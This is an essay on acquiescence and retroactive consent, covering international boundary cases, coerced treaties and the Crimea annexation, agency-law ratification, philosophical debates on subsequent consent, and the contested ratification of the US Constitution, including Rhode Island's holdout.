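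Dugard (2008), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, pointed out that Singapore had been silent too. It did not react when Malaysia signed an oil agreement covering the surrounding waters in 1968 or extended its territorial sea in 1969. It flew a naval ensign over the lighthouse instead of its national flag, and between 1847 and 1995 it published no map showing the island as its own. Dugard also doubted that the 1953 letter could carry so much weight. Its author wrote of "ownership", which a landlord can have without being sovereign. Britain controlled Johor's foreign affairs at the time, and Singapore put the letter in its archives without telling anyone.

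The dissenters seem to have the stronger argument about silence. If each state failed to answer the other, it is hard to see why silence should count against only one of them. In the letter, however, Johor did answer a question, and without that answer the majority would have had very little to support its conclusion. The case therefore shows less about the legal effect of silence than people often suppose.

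### Three islands in Corisco Bay

The International Court of Justice's *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025) concerned three uninhabited islets off the coast of Central Africa that no treaty had given to any state. The Court held, by thirteen votes to two, that Spain had title when its colony of Equatorial Guinea became independent in 1968, because Spain had deliberately displayed authority over the islets and no other state had contested this. France, which ruled neighbouring Gabon, had not protested. After its own independence, Gabon went further and signed a protocol in 1962 that required it to get Spain's permission to work on one of the islets.

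On the mainland, Spain had run schools, courts and censuses in towns beyond the line set by a 1900 treaty, and Equatorial Guinea argued that France had accepted a new boundary by its conduct. The Court held that the boundary had not moved, because France had protested against Spanish incursions and had continued to rely on the old line.

The Court also treated silence as evidence against a supposed agreement. Gabon relied on a convention that the two presidents were said to have signed in 1974. The Court assumed that they had signed something, but noted that neither side mentioned it in several rounds of talks between 1979 and 2003 on the issues it was supposed to settle. It concluded that the two states had never regarded the document as a treaty. Physical control didn't decide the matter either. According to DW, Gabonese troops had forcibly removed Equatorial Guinean soldiers from the largest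 islet in 1972.

Judge Yusuf voted with the majority but objected to its reasoning, which treated a colonial power's display of authority in occupied African territory as a source of title. His objection matters for imposed settlements in general because the Court asked whether other states had contested Spain's authority, and the only other state in a position to do so was a second colonial power. Nobody lived on these islets, but under the same test the residents' protests would not count on an inhabited island either.

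### Why states keep quiet

Governments often have reasons for silence that are unrelated to agreement. A state may want to keep its options open, or it may not recognize the government making the claim. It may hope for a trade deal or fear losing one. Azaria has been running an anonymous questionnaire for government legal advisers that lists eleven such possible reasons. Between them, the advisers who replied had encountered all eleven. None of the replies came from the Asian and Pacific group of states, which is unfortunate because the silent parties in the two best-known cases were Thailand and Malaysia.

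A state may give a court reasons for its silence, but judges rarely accept them. Good neighbourliness, domestic politics and economic need have all failed as explanations, and Azaria's examples include the temple case and the 2025 decision.

Her questionnaire also asked about rules that protect every state, such as the ban on the use of force. It asked whether third states must object to an attacking state's new legal excuse to prevent it from becoming law. The advisers disagreed, and some didn't know. Azaria thinks most third states need not object, because otherwise the rules that protect every state would be the easiest to weaken. But if government lawyers don't know whether their states are expected to respond, those states' silence can hardly show that they agree.

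### Consent or stable expectations

These excuses can test whether acquiescence is a kind of consent. If it were, a sincere private reason for silence ought to defeat the inference that the state consented, but courts look instead at what other states could reasonably conclude. In the temple case, the Court thought Thailand had accepted the map line "even if she believed it incorrect". In 1984 it defined acquiescence as a tacit recognition, shown by conduct, "which the other party may interpret as consent".

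Azaria calls acquiescence a presumption of acceptance. A judge who has to decide a case but cannot know what a state's silence meant will presume that the state accepted. The presumption rests partly on probability, since governments usually protest quickly when someone threatens their territory. It will sometimes be wrong, but the law tolerates the error to keep relations between states predictable and to allow the law to develop. Azaria compares it to the presumption of innocence, which Jeremy Bentham defended by arguing that a wrongful acquittal harms society less than a wrongful conviction. In an earlier lecture, *Not All State Silences 'Speak'*, she said that a silent state may be trying to hide what it thinks, and concluded that a state's consent to foreign force on its own soil can't be presumed.

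Stability alone doesn't explain the rules, though. Judges who wanted only to protect settled expectations could award land to whoever had held it longest, without asking what the other side knew or whether it could respond. Simma and Abraham point out that no exercise of authority, however long, can displace an existing sovereign who has neither consented nor acquiesced. Concern for stability can also favour either party. In Pedra Branca the Court gave the stability of sovereignty as its reason for requiring that any transfer be "manifested clearly and without any doubt", a requirement that ought to have helped Malaysia.

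Acquiescence is probably best understood as a rule about when a state loses its right to object. Its conditions make real agreement likely but don't guarantee it. That is a good reason to leave many old borders where they are, and it resembles Hume's case for respecting long possession. But it does little to establish a ruler's right to govern the people inside those borders, because governments keep silent on behalf of their populations, often without asking them. When Siam accepted the French map, it was an absolute monarchy, and Cambodia was a protectorate whose foreign relations France conducted. Thailand's silence settled what it could claim against Cambodia, but not whether the people near the temple had accepted anyone's rule.

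### Treaties signed under threat

Even between states, acquiescence can repair only some defects. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state loses the right to challenge a treaty if it discovers a flaw and then behaves as though the treaty were valid. The rule applies to flaws such as mistake, fraud, the bribery of a negotiator and a negotiator's lack of authority.

Article 45 does not cover coercion. A treaty has no legal effect if a negotiator signed it because he was personally threatened (Article 51), and it is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the principles of the UN Charter (Article 52). Article 45 also does not cover treaties that conflict with a peremptory norm (Article 53), which is a rule, such as the ban on aggression, that states can't set aside even by agreement.

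The distinction makes sense on a consent theory. A government that discovers a fraud can decide freely what to do about it, whereas one that signed under threat may keep quiet because the threat remains. In its 1966 commentary, the International Law Commission accepted that a state freed from the threat might want to keep the treaty, but held that it would in effect have to conclude a new one, as the other side's equal. So later consent can authorize the arrangement from then on, but it can't make the original treaty valid.

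A waiver of a peremptory norm fails for a different reason. These norms protect all states, so the two that signed the treaty have no standing to waive them for the others.

These rules came too late for most colonial borders. When France and Siam signed their treaties in 1904 and 1907, international law did not treat threats against a state as grounds for voiding a treaty, and later rules generally do not apply retroactively. Many older border treaties therefore remain valid despite pressure that would void them if they were signed today. Stability is a reason to accept this, but it is not the same as the consent of the states that signed.

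### Crimea and the duty not to recognize

A conqueror doesn't need a treaty if enough other states come to treat the land as his. The duty of non-recognition in international law is meant to prevent this. In 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognize changes Japan had made by force in Manchuria. The UN General Assembly declared in 1970 that no state should recognize territory taken by force as lawfully acquired. In 2001 the International Law Commission extended the duty to any situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, and added that states must not help maintain such a situation.

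Non-recognition can outlast a long occupation. The United States and many other countries never recognized the Soviet Union's 1940 annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. When the three regained independence in 1991, they did so as the same states that had existed before the annexation.

Russian forces seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014, and Russia annexed it in March after a referendum held under their control. Later that month the General Assembly called on all states not to recognize any change in Crimea's status, by 100 votes to 11 with 58 abstentions. Ukraine has protested from the start, so Russia could not show acquiescence even under the ordinary rules. The abstentions don't amount to recognition either. Azaria argues that only very weighty evidence, such as many states making the same clear claim in a debate open to every state, could show that states had accepted an exception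 to a peremptory rule. She warns that a rule can fall into disuse if enough states let enough breaches pass, though she sees no evidence that the ban on force is close to that.

Recognition has still become a bargaining point. In April 2025, an American proposal for ending the war in Ukraine would have had the United States legally recognize Russian control over Crimea. A 28-point American draft that November would have recognized Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as Russian, but only "de facto". This means accepting that Russia controls the land without accepting that it has a right to it. Lawyers can argue about whether de facto recognition breaches the duty not to recognize territory taken by force, but full legal recognition plainly would.

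If Russia obtained a treaty ceding Crimea through its unlawful use of force, Article 52 would make the treaty void even if Ukraine had signed it, and Ukraine's later silence could not make it valid. This makes it hard to end such a war by an agreement on territory. A government may reasonably decide to stop fighting for land that it still has a right to, but on the Commission's reasoning, it would give up that right only by agreeing to the cession again once it was free to refuse.

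## Consent given after the act

Agency law gives later approval more effect than the law on treaties signed under threat does. If someone makes a deal in your name without permission, your later approval can make it binding from the day it was made. This is the clearest legal example of retroactive approval, so it is a natural model for anyone who thinks a people can ratify what others did in its name.

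### How agency law lets approval work backwards

An agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, set out the American rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which deals with ratification in sections 4.01 to 4.08. To ratify is to affirm another person's earlier act, which then has effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority", according to the definition quoted in the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*.

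Suppose you own a bike shop and send your assistant out with five dollars for a cup of coffee. He comes back with a $12,000 espresso machine bought on your account. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), which supplies the example, concludes that he probably had no authority to buy it. If you also gave the dealer no reason to think he had that authority, you can send the machine back. Or you can tell the dealer that you will keep it, which makes the contract binding on you both as of the day of the purchase.

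You can adopt a purchase your assistant has already made by approving it, but only if he acted for you or at least claimed to. If he bought the machine for his own kitchen, you can't take over the bargain by approving it. A general who seizes power in the people's name might meet this condition, but a king who annexes a province for his crown does not, because he doesn't claim to be acting for the people who live there.

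Ratification also requires that you know the material facts. If the assistant also signed a five-year service plan and didn't tell you, your approval doesn't bind you. Casebriefs' *Botticello v. Stefanovicz* describes a husband who leased out a farm with an option to buy, though he owned only half of it. His wife received some of the proceeds, but the court found no ratification because she didn't know what deal the money came from.

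Taking money isn't always a clear sign of approval. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, describes a Colorado client whose lawyer settled his claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client then recovered the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other side's insurer argued that this ratified the settlement, but the court wouldn't infer ratification without further evidence. By the same reasoning, a woman who draws her pension from a new regime hasn't thereby approved of how it came to power.

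Silence can amount to ratification if you learn that someone made a contract in your name without authority and you keep the benefit, for example by serving customers for months with an espresso machine they bought. Legal systems disagree about whether ignoring a request to ratify counts as approval. Under German law, the dealer who sold the machine can ask whether you ratify, and if you don't reply within two weeks, you are treated as having refused. An early version of a European set of contract principles treated the same silence as approval, but a later version reversed this. If a government applied the German rule to its own subjects, their silence would count as refusal, and it would lose most of the tacit approval it claims.

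If your assistant buys a machine without authority and you later approve the purchase, your approval covers the whole transaction. You can't keep the machine and reject the service plan, and if the assistant lied to the dealer to close the deal, you are responsible for the lie too. This rule protects the dealer, who agreed to the terms as a package. Rulers who demand a single yes or no to an entire constitution can't rely on the rule in the same way, because they wrote the package themselves.

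In American law, you can ratify a purchase someone made on your behalf without authority only if you existed at the time, but you need legal capacity only when you ratify it. A shop owner who was a minor when someone bought a machine for the shop can therefore approve the purchase on coming of age. English law requires capacity at both times.

Ratification can also come too late. Section 4.05 protects third parties from a ratification that would be unfair to them, so in America the dealer can withdraw at any time before you ratify, whereas in England he can't, because your ratification is backdated to before he withdrew. Section 4.08 also protects him through estoppel, for example if he turns away another buyer because you seemed to have ratified.

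A principal who ratifies her agent's unauthorized act normally gives up her claims against him, but not if she ratified it only to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's example, an agent lends out the principal's money without permission and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what she can, which treats the loan as hers, but she can still sue the agent. French and Belgian law also let a principal ratify a deal while expressly reserving her rights against the agent. Similarly, a people could keep a constitution because replacing it would be dangerous, and still put the generals who imposed it on trial.

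Agency law therefore supports retroactive cure much less than its wording suggests. It settles who owes what under a willingly made deal. American courts also use ratification to hold a principal liable when an agent injures an outsider, and DeMott thinks this use may matter more there than its use in contracts. If your assistant hits a customer and you ratify that, the customer keeps her claim against the assistant and can also sue you.

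### A company that didn't exist yet

The English rule that a principal must already exist comes from *Kelner v Baxter* (1866). Kelner, a wine merchant, sold £900 worth of wine to Baxter and two others, who signed on behalf of a hotel company they were about to form. The company came into existence and approved the purchase but collapsed before paying, by which time the wine was gone. Kelner sued the three men, who argued that the company now owed the debt.

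The court held them personally liable. According to isurv's *Kelner v Baxter*, anyone who claims to sign as an agent but has no principal at the time is personally liable. Chief Justice Erle called the company "a totally new creature", with no rights or obligations from anything done before it existed. It could have bought the wine only by making a new contract with Kelner. Some legislatures later changed the rule. South Africa's, for example, let a new company ratify written contracts that its promoters had made for it.

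Someone born after a coup is in the same position as the hotel company. She can agree to be governed from now on, but she cannot ratify the coup, because the plotters could not have acted for someone who did not yet exist. The problem is harder when the founding document itself creates the people.

### From a parent's wager to a waiver

Philosophers came to the subject through parents and children. Gerald Dworkin's "Paternalism" (1972) described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognize their wisdom, and called this "future-oriented consent". Rosemary Carter's "Justifying Paternalism" (1977) developed the suggestion into a theory. Van De Veer's "Paternalism and Subsequent Consent" (1979) sets out Carter's conditions. Roughly, you may interfere with someone for her own good if she explicitly consents beforehand or afterwards, or if she is disposed to consent once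 someone asks her or gives her relevant information.

This last option is very permissive. A person can be disposed to consent without ever consenting, so it counts hypothetical consent as actual consent.

Van De Veer raised another objection to the theory. If you have a right until you give it up, you still had it when somebody interfered with you, and he found it "surpassingly mysterious" how giving it up later could change that. By 2009 most philosophers mentioned subsequent consent only to dismiss it, but Chwang set out to revive it. He tries to show that each objection applies just as much to consent given in advance. Everybody accepts that advance consent can make an act permissible, so the objection can't be decisive.

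Chwang thinks critics confuse consent with gratitude. In his story of the prankster and the scorpion, the owner of the bag is glad but still wants to be paid. Van De Veer used a similar case against subsequent consent in a 1986 book. Hoodlums knock you out, and you miss a plane that later explodes. You are grateful but still think they wronged you. Chwang thinks this shows only that gratitude isn't consent. He also gives an example of consent without gratitude. A graduate student cited a draft of his article and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish to be cited, but he told the student he didn't mind.

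Most evidence that people accept a settlement is evidence that they are glad about the result. People who cheer a liberating army may be glad that the old regime has gone and still want compensation for their bombed houses.

### Chwang's replies to the critics

Peter Gardner called talk of subsequent consent odd because consenting, like giving permission, concerns the present or the future. Chwang answers that giving up a claim to redress after the act is not mysterious. He adds that you can get a bank loan today because you will repay it later.

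The answer about redress is right, but it explains only how a complaint can end. The graduate student acted without the permission he needed, and Chwang then let him off. The comparison with a loan doesn't help, because the bank lends expecting you to repay, and you still got the loan even if you never do.

Van De Veer also objected that subsequent consent makes the rightness of an act depend on luck, since lightning might strike the person before she consents. Chwang replies that we can judge acts either by the facts or by what the agent could reasonably expect. If we judge by the facts, requiring advance consent also makes rightness depend on luck, because someone might trick a surgeon into believing a patient had agreed. If we judge by reasonable expectations, the surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did someone who had good reason to expect consent that lightning then prevented.

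The parallel holds, but if a reasonable expectation of consent is enough, actual consent is unnecessary, and a usurper whose opinion research reliably predicted approval could be entitled to rule before anyone had approved of him. Chwang's best example is John Stuart Mill's officer, who grabs a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. The officer has no time to warn the man, whereas people who impose constitutions usually could have asked for consent first.

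Tziporah Kasachkoff asked how we should judge an intervention that a person comes to be grateful for and later regrets. Chwang points out that a patient can also waver right up to her operation. Any rule for choosing which of her opinions counts beforehand, such as Joel Feinberg's suggestion that the most voluntary one does, can also be applied afterwards.

A surgeon should not begin until the patient has decided whether to consent. Consent after an act has no such deadline, so if it could make the act right, the question would stay open for as long as the person lived. Many legal systems avoid this problem by limiting the time in which a principal can ratify an agent's act. Nobody has set a comparable limit for public opinion about a revolution.

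Chwang has more trouble with consent that the intervention itself produces. If a scientist brainwashes someone into approving, the person's opinion before the brainwashing should count for more. But a child raised in a cult has no earlier opinion, so Chwang can appeal only to his loosely defined rule against bypassing a person's reason.

His general strategy also works less well here. Brainwashing someone into consenting in advance requires a separate act, but when consent comes afterwards, the act that requires it can also cause it. A government that takes power and then runs the schools for thirty years can lead people to endorse its rule, even if it never sets out to do so.

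The most serious objection concerns rape. Chwang imagines a Don Juan who ignores women's refusals because he has good reason to believe that they always change their minds afterwards, but what he does is still rape. Chwang suggests that we are probably picturing women who are glad afterwards, which isn't the same as consenting, and that if they weren't glad but truly didn't mind, Don Juan's act was arguably permissible. This conclusion is very hard to accept, and it counts against the idea that not minding afterwards can make an act permissible.

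Chwang's other reply is better. A man also commits rape if he goes ahead with a woman who agreed yesterday but refuses today, and nobody concludes that advance consent is worthless. In sexual matters, a refusal at the time outweighs consent given earlier or later. Chwang treats sex as a special case because it is so intimate. But if a refusal has this force because so much is at stake for the person refusing, it should have the same force when a new regime jails or conscripts someone who protests.

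### What criminal courts do

Witmer-Rich's case of the borrowed mule is a rare exception to the strict rule that consent given after an act does not excuse it. A Vermont court held in 1860 that a woman's later consent had never excused a completed rape, and courts don't reduce the charge to an attempt either. English law once took a different view. The Statute of Westminster of 1285 made it a crime to ravish a woman who had assented neither before "nor after".

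Courts give slightly more weight to consent given well in advance than to consent given after the act. They usually let people change their minds, but a borrower who has agreed that the lender may repossess her car can't withdraw her agreement when she defaults. Witmer-Rich uses the rules on advance and later consent to test theories of why consent matters. On Mill's view, courts should welcome consent given in hindsight. If consent mattered because each person is sovereign over her own life, as Feinberg thought, courts should let people bind themselves in advance far more often than they do.

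Witmer-Rich concludes that Joseph Raz's view fits both rules. Raz held that living by one's own choices is part of a good life, which the state should promote. Approval afterwards comes too late to be such a choice, and an irrevocable promise reduces a person's control over what comes next.

The legal rule doesn't settle the moral question, since courts may have practical reasons for it, such as protecting victims from pressure to forgive. But that reason is even stronger when the offender runs the government.

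### Permission that nobody can take back

Sun's *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (2025) discusses a viral video in which a woman, Jessica, stands on a cliff waiting to swing into a canyon. She is too frightened to jump and begs her boyfriend, Clayton, not to push her, but he does. Jessica had told Clayton earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and she was glad afterwards. Sun argues that neither her earlier request nor her later gladness gave him permission.

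Sun argues against Chwang with the case of a surgeon who repairs a patient's broken nose and also reshapes it, though the patient has clearly refused cosmetic work. The patient loves the result. Chwang could answer that the patient is merely glad, so Sun changes the case to one where the patient is upset and stops minding only after some years. Chwang's account implies that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which Sun finds implausible.

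Chwang might reply that anger can fade without anyone deciding to waive anything. But even if the patient writes to the surgeon and gives up every claim against him, it still seems that the surgeon wronged the patient and that the patient has let the matter drop. That supports treating subsequent consent as forgiveness rather than as something that retroactively removes the wrong.

Sun also gives two arguments against irrevocable consent. First, such consent can rarely be informed enough. You might know everything about a dress and still be in no position to agree to wear it, unaltered, to a gala in a year, because you don't know how you will have changed. Second, people need to be able to protect their bodies when they feel threatened, even if fear has clouded their judgement, and their earlier selves have no authority to take that protection away. Sun limits the conclusion to consent about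 the body and accepts that a gift of property can be irrevocable.

Government falls somewhere between the two, because it takes people's property through taxes and acts on their bodies through prison and conscription. The argument about information seems to apply to both, and it grows stronger the longer a settlement is meant to last. A people that ratifies an order it can never change is also trying to bind later generations, about whom it knows very little.

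### When a people consents

In all of these examples, the person who consents is the person who was wronged. When a people approves a settlement, those who approve it are rarely the same group as those who were wronged.

Company law has a procedure for collective approval. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* explains that stockholders can ratify a disloyal act by those who run the company if they know all the relevant facts and nobody coerces them. A majority can usually do this on behalf of everyone, which is reasonable because people who buy shares know that majorities will decide. But Delaware's supreme court held in *Michelson v. Duncan* (1979) that ratifying a waste of the company's assets requires the agreement of every stockholder.

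Unlike shareholders, people who live through a coup did not choose to take part. The coup wrongs all of them by not asking for their consent, and it also wrongs some of them individually. Suppose soldiers jail a newspaper editor, and 90 per cent of voters later approve the new constitution. The voters may give up their own complaints about how the constitution began, but they can't give up the editor's complaint about being jailed. If they also knowingly approve of the jailing, they take on some responsibility for it, on the model of agency law.

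A defender of the settlement could reply that no political order would begin if each dissenter had a veto, and that democracies routinely let majorities bind everyone. This is a good argument for letting a majority authorize a government from now on, because people who share a country need some way to make common decisions. But it doesn't let the majority forgive the editor's jailers on her behalf, because that isn't a common decision. A legislature can pass an amnesty that stops the courts from hearing her complaint, but this doesn't make the complaint unfounded.

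The people the soldiers killed can't ratify anything. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), even authority a principal has already given ends when the agent learns of her death. An executor can settle a dead woman's claim for money, because the claim belongs to her estate, but he can't consent to the shooting on her behalf.

Those with the gravest complaints are therefore missing from every later vote, and each year fewer people remain who could waive a complaint about the founding. After a century or so, none are left. Their descendants may be glad of the founding, perhaps because they would never have been born without it, but they cannot waive their ancestors' complaints.

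## Founding documents approved by the people they create

Under the English rule about the hotel company, a body can't ratify what others did in its name before it existed. Many constitutions depend on something at least as odd, because a people must approve the document that makes it a people. The United States Constitution begins "We the People of the United States", but when delegates wrote those words in 1787, Americans lived in thirteen states joined in a loose league. The delegates also broke the league's rules for changing its terms, and their supporters argued that popular approval would make up for this.

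### Thirteen legislatures or nine conventions

The states had formed the league under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781. Article XIII declared the union perpetual and allowed no change unless Congress agreed and the legislature of every state then confirmed it. One state could therefore block any change. Rhode Island did so in 1782, when it alone refused to let Congress tax imports to pay the war debt, according to *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023) by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC).

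In February 1787 Congress called a convention in Philadelphia "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles ...". The delegates were to report their alterations to Congress and the state legislatures. They wrote a new constitution instead. Under its Article VII, ratification by conventions in nine states was enough to establish it "between the States so ratifying the Same" (quoted in Maggs 2009). This removed Congress's right to approve the change, bypassed the state legislatures and dropped the requirement that all states agree.

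Kay (1987), in *The Illegality of the Constitution*, shows that the delegates knew they were acting outside the Articles of Confederation. The convention cut a request for Congress's approval from an early draft, and one delegate explained that this would save Congress from acting against the Articles that gave it its authority. James Wilson of Pennsylvania opposed asking the legislatures because he knew they would refuse. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts warned that if nine states out of thirteen could dissolve the old compact, six out of nine could dissolve the new one. Gouverneur Morris replied that the people could change a government by going outside its legal forms, and others added that the Constitution would bind only the states that ratified it.

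### Madison's defence

James Madison, a delegate from Virginia, defended the convention in *The Federalist 40*, published in January 1788. He argued first that it had kept to its instructions. Congress wanted a government adequate to the country's needs, he said, and if revising the Articles couldn't produce one, the delegates had to put that goal first. Kay finds this highly implausible given the words "sole and express purpose". John Lansing of New York had told the convention that his state would never have sent delegates if it had expected them to plan a national government.

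Madison admitted one departure, dropping the requirement of unanimity. He thought it absurd to let one perverse or corrupt state decide the fate of the other twelve, and then dismissed the objection because the Constitution's critics had hardly raised it.

Madison's better argument is that the convention could only give advice. Its draft was "of no more consequence than the paper on which it is written" until the people approved it, and their approval would "blot out all antecedent errors and irregularities". But if the draft was only advice, approval had little to excuse. A homeowner has nothing to forgive a contractor who sends an unrequested quotation but does no work. In this respect the Constitution began better than most imposed settlements, since nobody governed under it until the state conventions had voted. The delegates had exceeded their instructions, but the states that gave those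 instructions could excuse them by ratifying.

Breaking the unanimity rule is harder to excuse by later ratification, because the rule protected each state against the other twelve. When New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify, in June 1788, its convention could give up New Hampshire's veto but not Rhode Island's. The nine states could authorize a government for themselves, but they had no authority to release themselves from their promise to the other four.

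Madison gave another answer in *The Federalist 43*. He compared the Articles to a treaty, which the parties may treat as void once one of them has broken it, and suggested that the states had broken this one many times. If he was right, the earlier breaches had freed the nine states to leave, and they would have been just as free if no convention had ever voted.

### Who voted

In most states, voters chose delegates to a convention rather than voting on the Constitution itself. Ten of the thirteen states had a property requirement for voting in 1790, according to a table in *State Voting Qualifications, 1776-1855*. The legal scholar Amar (2021), in *The Year That Changed Everything*, counts eight states that lowered or dropped the usual requirements for these elections, and none that raised them. New York let all free adult male citizens vote. New Jersey's constitution let women vote if they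 had enough property, and Macmillan's *Who Are "the People"?* reports that a few began to do so in the 1780s. Women could not vote in the other states, and enslaved people could not vote in any state.

Amar writes that never before had so many people played so direct a part in deciding their collective fate. That may well be true as a comparison between Americans and other people of their time, and it gives the conventions a better claim to speak for the country than a king would have had. But it does not give them the consent of anyone they left out.

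*The Founding Revisited* (Klarman 2011), a review of Pauline Maier's history of the US Constitution's ratification, recounts how supporters in the Pennsylvania legislature forcibly rounded up opponents to make a quorum. Publishers there printed accounts of the state convention that left out the opposition's speeches. New York's voters elected a convention with a solid majority of opponents, but it narrowly ratified after New York City threatened to secede from the state. In Massachusetts, by contrast, the losers accepted defeat more easily because they felt the other side had heard them out.

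### Rhode Island says no, then yes

Rhode Island sent no delegates to the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia. The Country party, which governed the state with the support of indebted farmers, had issued paper money and was using it to pay off the state's debt at a fraction of its value. The Constitution would ban state paper money. When supporters asked for a ratifying convention, the legislature submitted the Constitution to the town meetings instead. CSAC's *Rhode Island Chronology, 1772–1790* (2023) lists most of the votes that followed.

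| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1788 | Town meetings vote on the Constitution | 238 for, 2,714 against |
| November 1788 | Lower house votes on calling a convention | Defeated, 40–14 |
| March 1789 | The same | Defeated, 36–19 |
| October 1789 | The same | Defeated, 39–17 |
| January 1790 | The same | Passed, 32–11; the governor breaks a 4–4 tie in the upper house |
| March 1790 | Convention votes on adjourning without a decision | Passed, 41–28 |
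| May 1790 | Convention votes on the Constitution | Ratified, 34–32 |

The referendum made the opposition look stronger than it was, because supporters in Newport and Providence boycotted it. Providence, with about five hundred qualified voters, recorded one vote against and none in favour. CSAC notes that fewer than half of the state's qualified voters took part. Still, only two of the thirty towns voted in favour.

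The new government started work in March 1789 without Rhode Island and North Carolina. North Carolina joined in November. Congress then prepared economic sanctions to begin on 15 January 1790 if Rhode Island had not called a convention by then, and the state called one two days late. In May the Senate voted 13 to 8, according to Voteview, for a bill to cut off trade by land and sea between Rhode Island and the rest of the country. The bill set a $500 fine and up to six months in prison for offenders, and demanded $25,000 from the state. Providence told its delegates to seek the protection of Congress if the convention refused to ratify. Less than two weeks after the Senate vote, Rhode Island ratified by a majority of two. Five opponents of the Constitution voted to ratify, and four more did not vote.

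With a margin that small, the threat very likely made some difference, but there were other reasons for the result. The state had finished paying off its debt by September 1789, so the Country party had less to lose, and the town of Portsmouth had already told its delegates to vote yes when the Senate acted.

Under the Articles, Rhode Islanders had a right to trade in the other states on equal terms. The other states had abandoned that agreement and were now offering its benefits back in return for ratification. This made the threat to stop trade harder to defend than if Rhode Island had always been foreign, since any country may stop trading with a foreign one. The $25,000 was the state's share of the old Confederation's expenses, so the Senate was enforcing its debts under the Articles after the other states had disregarded Rhode Island's veto. The Constitution bound only those who ratified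 it, as its supporters had promised at Philadelphia, but they had also made refusal much more expensive.

### Why the old law can't authorize the new

Kay thinks the breach of the Articles was no accident, because every legal system ultimately rests on something other than law. A city ordinance is valid because the city charter allows it, the charter because of a state statute, and the statute because of a constitution, but no further law makes the constitution valid. Kay borrows H. L. A. Hart's idea that a legal system has an ultimate rule for identifying valid law, which exists only because people in the system accept it. A lawyer can test a statute against this rule, but no legal test can show which ultimate rule is right.

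People can't legally replace a legal system's ultimate rule. If that rule authorizes a change, it remains the ultimate rule, however much the contents of the law alter. If it doesn't, the change is revolutionary, even if it is peaceful. Judges deciding whether a coup has become lawful face the same problem. Kay cites the political scientist John Burgess's remark that if Julius Caesar or Napoleon had done what the Philadelphia delegates did, people would have called it a coup d'état.

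Kay says that the Constitution gained "legitimacy" because it fit American beliefs, above all the belief that the people are sovereign. By "legitimacy" he means acceptance, so his argument can't show that any particular founder had a right to rule. It does show that illegality alone doesn't disqualify a founding, since every new legal order has to begin with some illegality.

Americans accepted the Constitution quickly. Luther Martin of Maryland, who had denounced it savagely, was soon known as a Federalist "bull-dog". Kay credits the open debate and Americans' respect for majority decisions, but he also thinks a constitution gains acceptance through its own momentum. The events that produced it may come to look respectable because people revere the result, in which case their reverence is poor evidence about the founding.

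### The circle

If the law can't authorize a constitution, perhaps the people can, but a group can't decide anything until it has a rule about who belongs to it and how many votes are enough. In 1788 approval by nine state conventions was enough to ratify the US Constitution because Article VII set that threshold, but Article VII itself had no force until nine conventions had approved the Constitution. The people therefore seem to need a constitution before they can act as a people to authorize one.

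In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that before asking how a people chooses a king, we should ask what makes it a people. His answer was a unanimous agreement, because majority votes bind people only if they have already agreed to majority rule. Anyone who refuses that first agreement remains a foreigner among citizens. On this view, Rhode Island in 1789 was outside the new nation, which had no authority over it.

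Rousseau found a second circle, in which people need public spirit to recognize good laws and vote for them, but acquire that spirit by living under good laws. He therefore imagined a lawgiver who holds no office, has no power to command, and wins people over by attributing his laws to the gods. Rousseau insisted that the laws would bind nobody until the people had freely voted for them. But voters who believe that a god wrote the laws don't know what they are approving, so they do not give informed consent.

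The French philosopher Jacques Derrida made a similar argument about the Declaration of Independence in a 1976 lecture. The men who signed it did so in the name of "the good People of these Colonies", but that people did not exist as an independent people able to authorize representatives until the Declaration. In Derrida's phrase, "the signature invents the signer", who is then treated as having authorized the signature all along. He points to the line that the colonies "are, and of Right ought to be" independent. If they were already independent, the Declaration merely reported it, and if they weren't, the signers had no authority to make them so. Derrida thinks the text works by leaving this undecided, and that the signers called on God as a last guarantor because they had no other.

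This reading is clever, but it exaggerates the paradox in the American case. The colonies already had assemblies and town meetings with generations of practice in making decisions. Thirteen existing peoples can agree to form a federation without paradox, as long as each speaks for itself. The same difficulty then arises over how each colony's own government was founded. Rhode Island's, for example, rested on a charter that Charles II had granted in 1663, which the state edited at independence and kept until 1842.

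The circle causes more trouble where people disagree about who belongs. In *Time and Sequence in Changes of Constitutional Regimes*, the political theorist Arato (2014) gives the example of Ukraine that year. One could say that the protesters in Kyiv were the people, or that the people had spoken in the previous election, which parties from the east had won. People also disagreed about whether only the country as a whole could decide its future or each region could decide for itself, which a vote can't settle because someone must first decide who votes.

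### Habermas looks forward

In a 2001 essay on constitutional democracy, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas took up a version of the problem raised by the American legal scholar Frank Michelman. Michelman had argued that a founding assembly can't democratically choose the rules for its own election, because an earlier assembly would have had to choose them, and so on without end. Habermas answered that we should stop looking backwards and see a democratic constitution as a project that each generation continues. The founders promised equal rights and kept the promise badly, but it gave later citizens a standard for criticizing them. As those citizens bring in the people whom the founders shut out, they better meet the conditions that the founding failed to meet. Habermas thought this works only if they see themselves as engaged in the same project as the founders.

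Habermas explains quite well why an American today might owe the Constitution some respect despite how it began. She can vote, argue and help to change it, which the women of 1788 could not. Later citizens can "complete" a founding as a builder completes a house, by adding the roof and leaving the foundations as they were. Habermas needs only this sense of "completing" to show that they may carry on with the constitution. To justify the founding itself, their work would have to retroactively give the delegates an authority they lacked, and he does not explain how it could.

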